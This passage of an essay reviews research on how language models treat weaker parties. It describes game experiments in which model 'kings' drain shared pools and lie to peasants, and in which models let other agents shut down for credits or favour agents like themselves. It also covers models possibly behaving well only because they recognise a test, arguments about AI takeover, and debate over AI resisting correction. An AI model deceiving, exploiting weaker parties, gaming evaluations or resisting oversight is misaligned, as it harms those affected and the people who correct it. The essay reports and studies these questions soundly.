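Suppose v and r are both 0.9, and F and R are both 12. If j is 0.9, the power-holder loses about 7.8 on average by abusing the farmers, so they are fairly safe. If j is 0.2, the power-holder gains about 5.8 on average, and better supervision makes things worse for the farmers. If v were only 0.3 with j still at 0.2, that gain would shrink to about 1.9, and an ordinary conscience might outweigh it, as it did for the participants who lied to Milgram's experimenter over the telephone.

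More oversight therefore helps the farmers only if the bracketed term is positive. Giving the weaker party a vote is one way to raise j, and it worked for Black Southerners once the federal government enforced their right to register. A small minority can still lose every election, so it also needs courts or allies that don't depend on the majority's approval.

Reach may be the hardest condition to meet when a party is very powerful. The diplomats, village officials, mayors and police officers in these studies all had someone far stronger above them, so none of the studies shows how to restrain a party stronger than everyone else. Leopold came closest to that position, but he needed loans from Belgium and recognition of his title from other governments. If he had needed neither, the Belgian parliament could not have taken the colony from him, no matter what Morel proved.

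## How language models treat weaker parties

An AI system could one day be stronger than everyone else, and its own dispositions might then be the only restraint on it. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of kindness, cruelty and excuses for cruelty. They then train it towards the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, for example, sets out the values that the company wants its Claude models to have.

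A language model's ethics could resemble those of the average person, since people wrote the text it learned from. They could be better, because developers can reward kindness far more consistently than people are rewarded for it in everyday life. They could also be worse, if later training rewards success regardless of who is harmed or only teaches the model to sound considerate. It is hard to tell which is true from ordinary conversations, because a chatbot with no power has few chances to exploit anyone. Researchers have therefore put models into games where they can take from weaker players.

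### Even splits

In the dictator games that Einwiller and colleagues ran, most models were more generous than people and split the money equally. When a model didn't split it equally, it usually gave away more than half, except for Qwen 2.5 7B, which more often kept the larger share. Most of the eight models were small or old even by 2025 standards, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

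Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, the researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times. Claude's and DeepSeek's answers hardly varied. Gemini gave away far more when the money was labelled "BTC" than when it was labelled "Bitcoin", though both names refer to the same currency. It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. When the researchers added the long background instructions from DeepSeek's chatbot, several models became much more generous.

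I think these results are weaker evidence about conscience than the human ones, because a model loses nothing by giving away $3, whereas a person can no longer spend it. Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about fairness, and an equal split is the obvious respectable answer.

A language model's generosity can also depend on the recipient. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes a game in which players could share 30 cents with someone who judged people by statistical likelihood or with someone who treated groups as equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always gave half to the person who treated groups as equal and nothing to the other, which matched the median human gifts. GPT-4o's median gift was half in both cases.

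### Kings over a shared pool

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the human experiment with bosses and kings into a harder test. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an agent could take up to $30. It earned a third of what it took, plus a quarter of what all four left behind. The remainder then doubled, up to $120, so the pool stayed full if the agents took no more than $60 in total. If less than $12 remained, the pool was permanently lost.

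In some games, one agent moved last, either as a boss with the usual $30 limit or as a king with no limit. In a final version, the king also told the other players, called peasants, how much was in the pool, and could lie. Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each game.

| Arrangement | All models: pool lasted 12 rounds (of 55 runs) | GPT-4o (of 5) | GPT-5 (of 5) | Gemini 3.1 Flash (of 5) |
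|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 52 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Boss | 36 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King | 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| King who can lie | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 sustained the pool among equals and under a boss, but under a king it lasted fewer than four rounds on average. Since the same model played every role, the difference must come from the rules. The prompts explained the payoffs but didn't instruct the agents to maximise them. The king's prompt also gave him a "sovereign right" to the remaining pool, which could have encouraged taking. But when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

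Five runs are few, and here they provide even less evidence than usual. Borah set the models to choose their most likely answer each time, so for several models the five runs were almost identical.

A bigger problem is that emptying the pool isn't the same as treating peasants unfairly. Suppose each peasant takes $12 a round, leaving $84. A king who takes all of the remainder earns $28 once. A king who takes only $24 earns $23 every round, or $276 over the game, because the $60 he leaves grows back to $120. Even a completely selfish king should therefore preserve the pool, so kings who emptied it were short-sighted as well as greedy.

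The peasants may also be to blame. GPT-5's peasants often took more than their sustainable share, and some reasoned that they should grab what they could before the king did.

Conversely, a pool can last while one agent takes much more than the rest. As boss, GPT-5 took about $30 in every round, while each worker took about $9. The total of about $57 was just within the limit because the workers held back enough to make room for the boss. These games still scored 0.938 on Borah's measure of equality, where 1 means that everyone earned the same. The score is high because all four agents also receive equal shares of what remains, and these shares make up most of their earnings. The games with GPT-5 as king scored slightly higher, at 0.952, although the pool collapsed.

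GPT-4o's king, which looks like the best case for goodwill, held back only while it needed a healthy pool. It usually took a moderate amount and kept the pool full for eleven rounds. In the twelfth, its taking jumped from about $15 to about $75, and its written reasoning was that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month. By the payoff rule, the extra $60 earned the king only $5 more and cost each peasant $15, for a total of $45. In the terms of the earlier model, d had restrained the king and c was close to zero.

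Some kings were clearly unfair. Borah's figures imply that Gemma 3 27B's king took about $93 in the first round, while each peasant got about $9. When the prompt told kings they could lie, the kings of the six models in Borah's main analysis announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Grok 4.1's king ended the first round with all $120, and its peasants got nothing.

### Penalties, publicity and newer models

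Matthew Barnett expects norms and penalties to restrain AI systems. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents that could contribute to a common fund, sometimes under a manager who could punish them. Grok 3 contributed in 16% of its decisions when it had no manager and couldn't talk to the others, in 95% when it could talk but had no manager, and in 100% when it could talk and a manager could punish it. Most of the increase therefore came from letting the agents talk, not from the threat of punishment.

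Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 kept all their promises about contributions when everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, and broke between 2% and 4.3% of them when the manager punished anonymously. Five trials per setup are too few to establish differences this small. Qwen Plus broke about 21% of its promises either way. The prompts told all the agents to maximise their own earnings. Mixed groups replaced their managers in only 4 of 48 elections, so elections did little to hold managers to account.

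Models can also do badly by trusting each other. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports a game in which a lone Llama agent seemed to treat the other players' announcements as commitments. Among four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 a round, while they earned 2.62 each. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned exactly as much as they did. The Llama agent could have played as the Claude agents did, so it was more gullible than powerless, but they still profited at its expense.

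In the newest test, Perrault and Wilder (*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, 2026) placed three models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1) in a simulated world where each AI agent pays 10 credits a round to keep running. An agent whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The tested model chose how many credits it and another agent would earn, and the other agent never learned of the choice.

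Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other agents' credits as highly as its own. It would shut down so that another agent could continue, and it refused to accept 100 credits in exchange for letting another agent shut down. Telling it that future partners would see its record changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol treated agents described as its own continuation, or as having similar goals, better than most others. With most kinds of partner, it took the 100 credits and let the other agent shut down in a minority of cases, but it did so often when the partner was a different model with similar capabilities. When told that future partners would see its record, Sol became more generous with credits but no less willing to let another agent shut down. GLM behaved much like Sol.

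This is the best evidence so far that a model can keep behaving well when no one is watching. However, Fable was more likely to let an agent shut down if that agent spent its spare credits on video games. Many people spend their spare money the same way, and a person whose safety depends on a stronger party approving of their hobbies is being treated humanely at best, not fairly.

Perrault and Wilder caution that current models don't have very stable dispositions, and that these results may not predict behaviour elsewhere. When they told the models that success meant a high average number of credits, Sol and GLM became much less cooperative, and Fable began to favour copies of itself. Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. Fable mentioned that possibility in only 4% of ordinary cases, but the figure rose only to 29% when the prompt said that it was in an evaluation, so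 its failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. The other agents were imaginary AI systems, and a model might treat people differently.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI seizing power would be less bad for the world than a human doing so. He first compares a future AI with a randomly chosen person. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both when nobody notices. Developers can watch an AI constantly during training, sometimes read its reasoning, and try to reward only good behaviour. Davidson therefore expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than most people do, and he thought the models of early 2025 already did.

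But he points out that a random AI is the wrong comparison, because only some AIs and some people would take over. An AI that took over would have escaped at least part of its training. People know roughly how much human values vary but much less about how much future AI values might vary, so the worst AIs could be much worse than the worst people.

Even if the typical AI has better values than the typical person, the AIs that seize power can have worse values than the people who do, because AIs may vary more. As an invented example, suppose we score values so that higher is better, and scores follow a bell curve in both groups. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and only those below −2 seize power. The people who seize power then average about −2.4, and the AIs about −3.6.

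Davidson doubts that a single cut-off like this is right. He argues that whether an agent takes over depends more on its respect for law and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. Training could fail to make an AI cooperative and still give it goals that people would mostly like. That is possible, but respect for other people's freedom is a large part of fair treatment. An AI that took power to make everyone happy would resemble the spaceship crew that moved a planet's inhabitants against their will.

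Humans who seize power are also worse than most people. Davidson expects them to be unusually self-obsessed, and he thinks people are more likely than AIs to act out of sadism or revenge. But he and Seth Herd both accept that a ruler who already has everything would have fewer reasons to mistreat anyone.

Davidson's main worry about his own argument is that future systems may spend most of their later training on automated tasks, such as writing software, with a computer program scoring the results. That could produce a strong drive to make progress and use resources efficiently, with little concern for anyone affected. Such an AI might use people's land without hating them. Sol and GLM became less cooperative once credits were the measure of success, which fits this worry, though they were responding to a prompt and hadn't been retrained. Davidson suggests training AI programmers in simulated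 companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how the AIs treat them.

### Its own morals or human correction

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people change its values. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* explains that researchers wanted this property because developers may get an AI's values wrong at first. They also expected it to be hard to achieve, since an agent with a goal usually has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.

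Critics reply that an AI which accepts any change is easy to turn evil, and they complain that researchers would have raised the alarm whether or not Claude resisted change. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* answers that researchers had spent almost a decade asking for AIs that accept correction.

In the LessWrong thread about Claude's constitution, cousin_it preferred moral AIs to obedient ones. Obedient AIs, cousin_it argued, would serve the governments, companies and rich individuals that own them, even if those owners wanted to dominate everyone else, while a moral AI might refuse. cousin_it also thought that corrigibility is about as hard to build as morality, since an AI that mustn't manipulate the people correcting it needs to know what counts as manipulation. But cousin_it preferred a fairly equal distribution of power to either kind of AI.

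Zack, who wrote the post, wants AIs to be moral agents in the long run but fears that developers will specify the wrong morality. He imagines an assistant that learns never to write erotica, and a superintelligent successor that concludes sexuality itself is wrong and alters everyone's body to remove it. If people can still correct the AI, they have a chance to stop this. An independent AI with bad values would be a stronger party that nobody could hold to account, even if it meant well. Zack also thinks that not interfering with retraining is a fairly simple requirement for today's systems, because doing nothing is hard to get wrong.

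Another commenter thought humans with corrigible AIs might handle the future more sensibly, because some people have shown they can make progress in philosophy and nobody yet knows how to build an AI that can.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers have a 20% chance of giving an AI dangerous values. If the AI acts independently, the risk of disaster is 20%. If it is corrigible and the people in charge are decent, they catch three-quarters of these mistakes, which cuts the risk to 5%. But if the people in charge want to abuse everyone else, a corrigible AI helps them, and disaster is certain. The total risk from a corrigible AI is then 14.5% if there is a 10% chance that the people in charge are abusive, and 24% if there is a 20% chance. Corrigibility is safer than independence as long as that chance is below about 16%.

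Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it not to undermine human oversight, but also to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have needed to seize power in the past. Claude can refuse an order without resisting retraining, just as a soldier can refuse to fire without overthrowing the general.

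Language models don't yet refuse very reliably when users ask for help taking power from others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on requests for help with shifting power. When users wanted to take power from someone else, the models refused 23.6% of the time. The rate was 41.3% when a whole society would lose power, but only 13.8% when an individual would. The requests didn't mention illegal or harmful methods, and many resembled ordinary ambition, such as wanting a superior's job, so it would be absurd to refuse them all. The researchers also turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which made refusals less common in a smaller test. But average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across models, so a user refused by one model can ask another.

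A model's refusal also protects people only while that model stays in use. Someone with sole control over training could replace it with one that obeys. If changing the model's values required the agreement of several parties who could inspect the change, anyone trying to seize power would have to win them over too. In the example above, cutting the chance of abuse from 20% to 5% would reduce the total risk with a corrigible AI from 24% to just under 10%.
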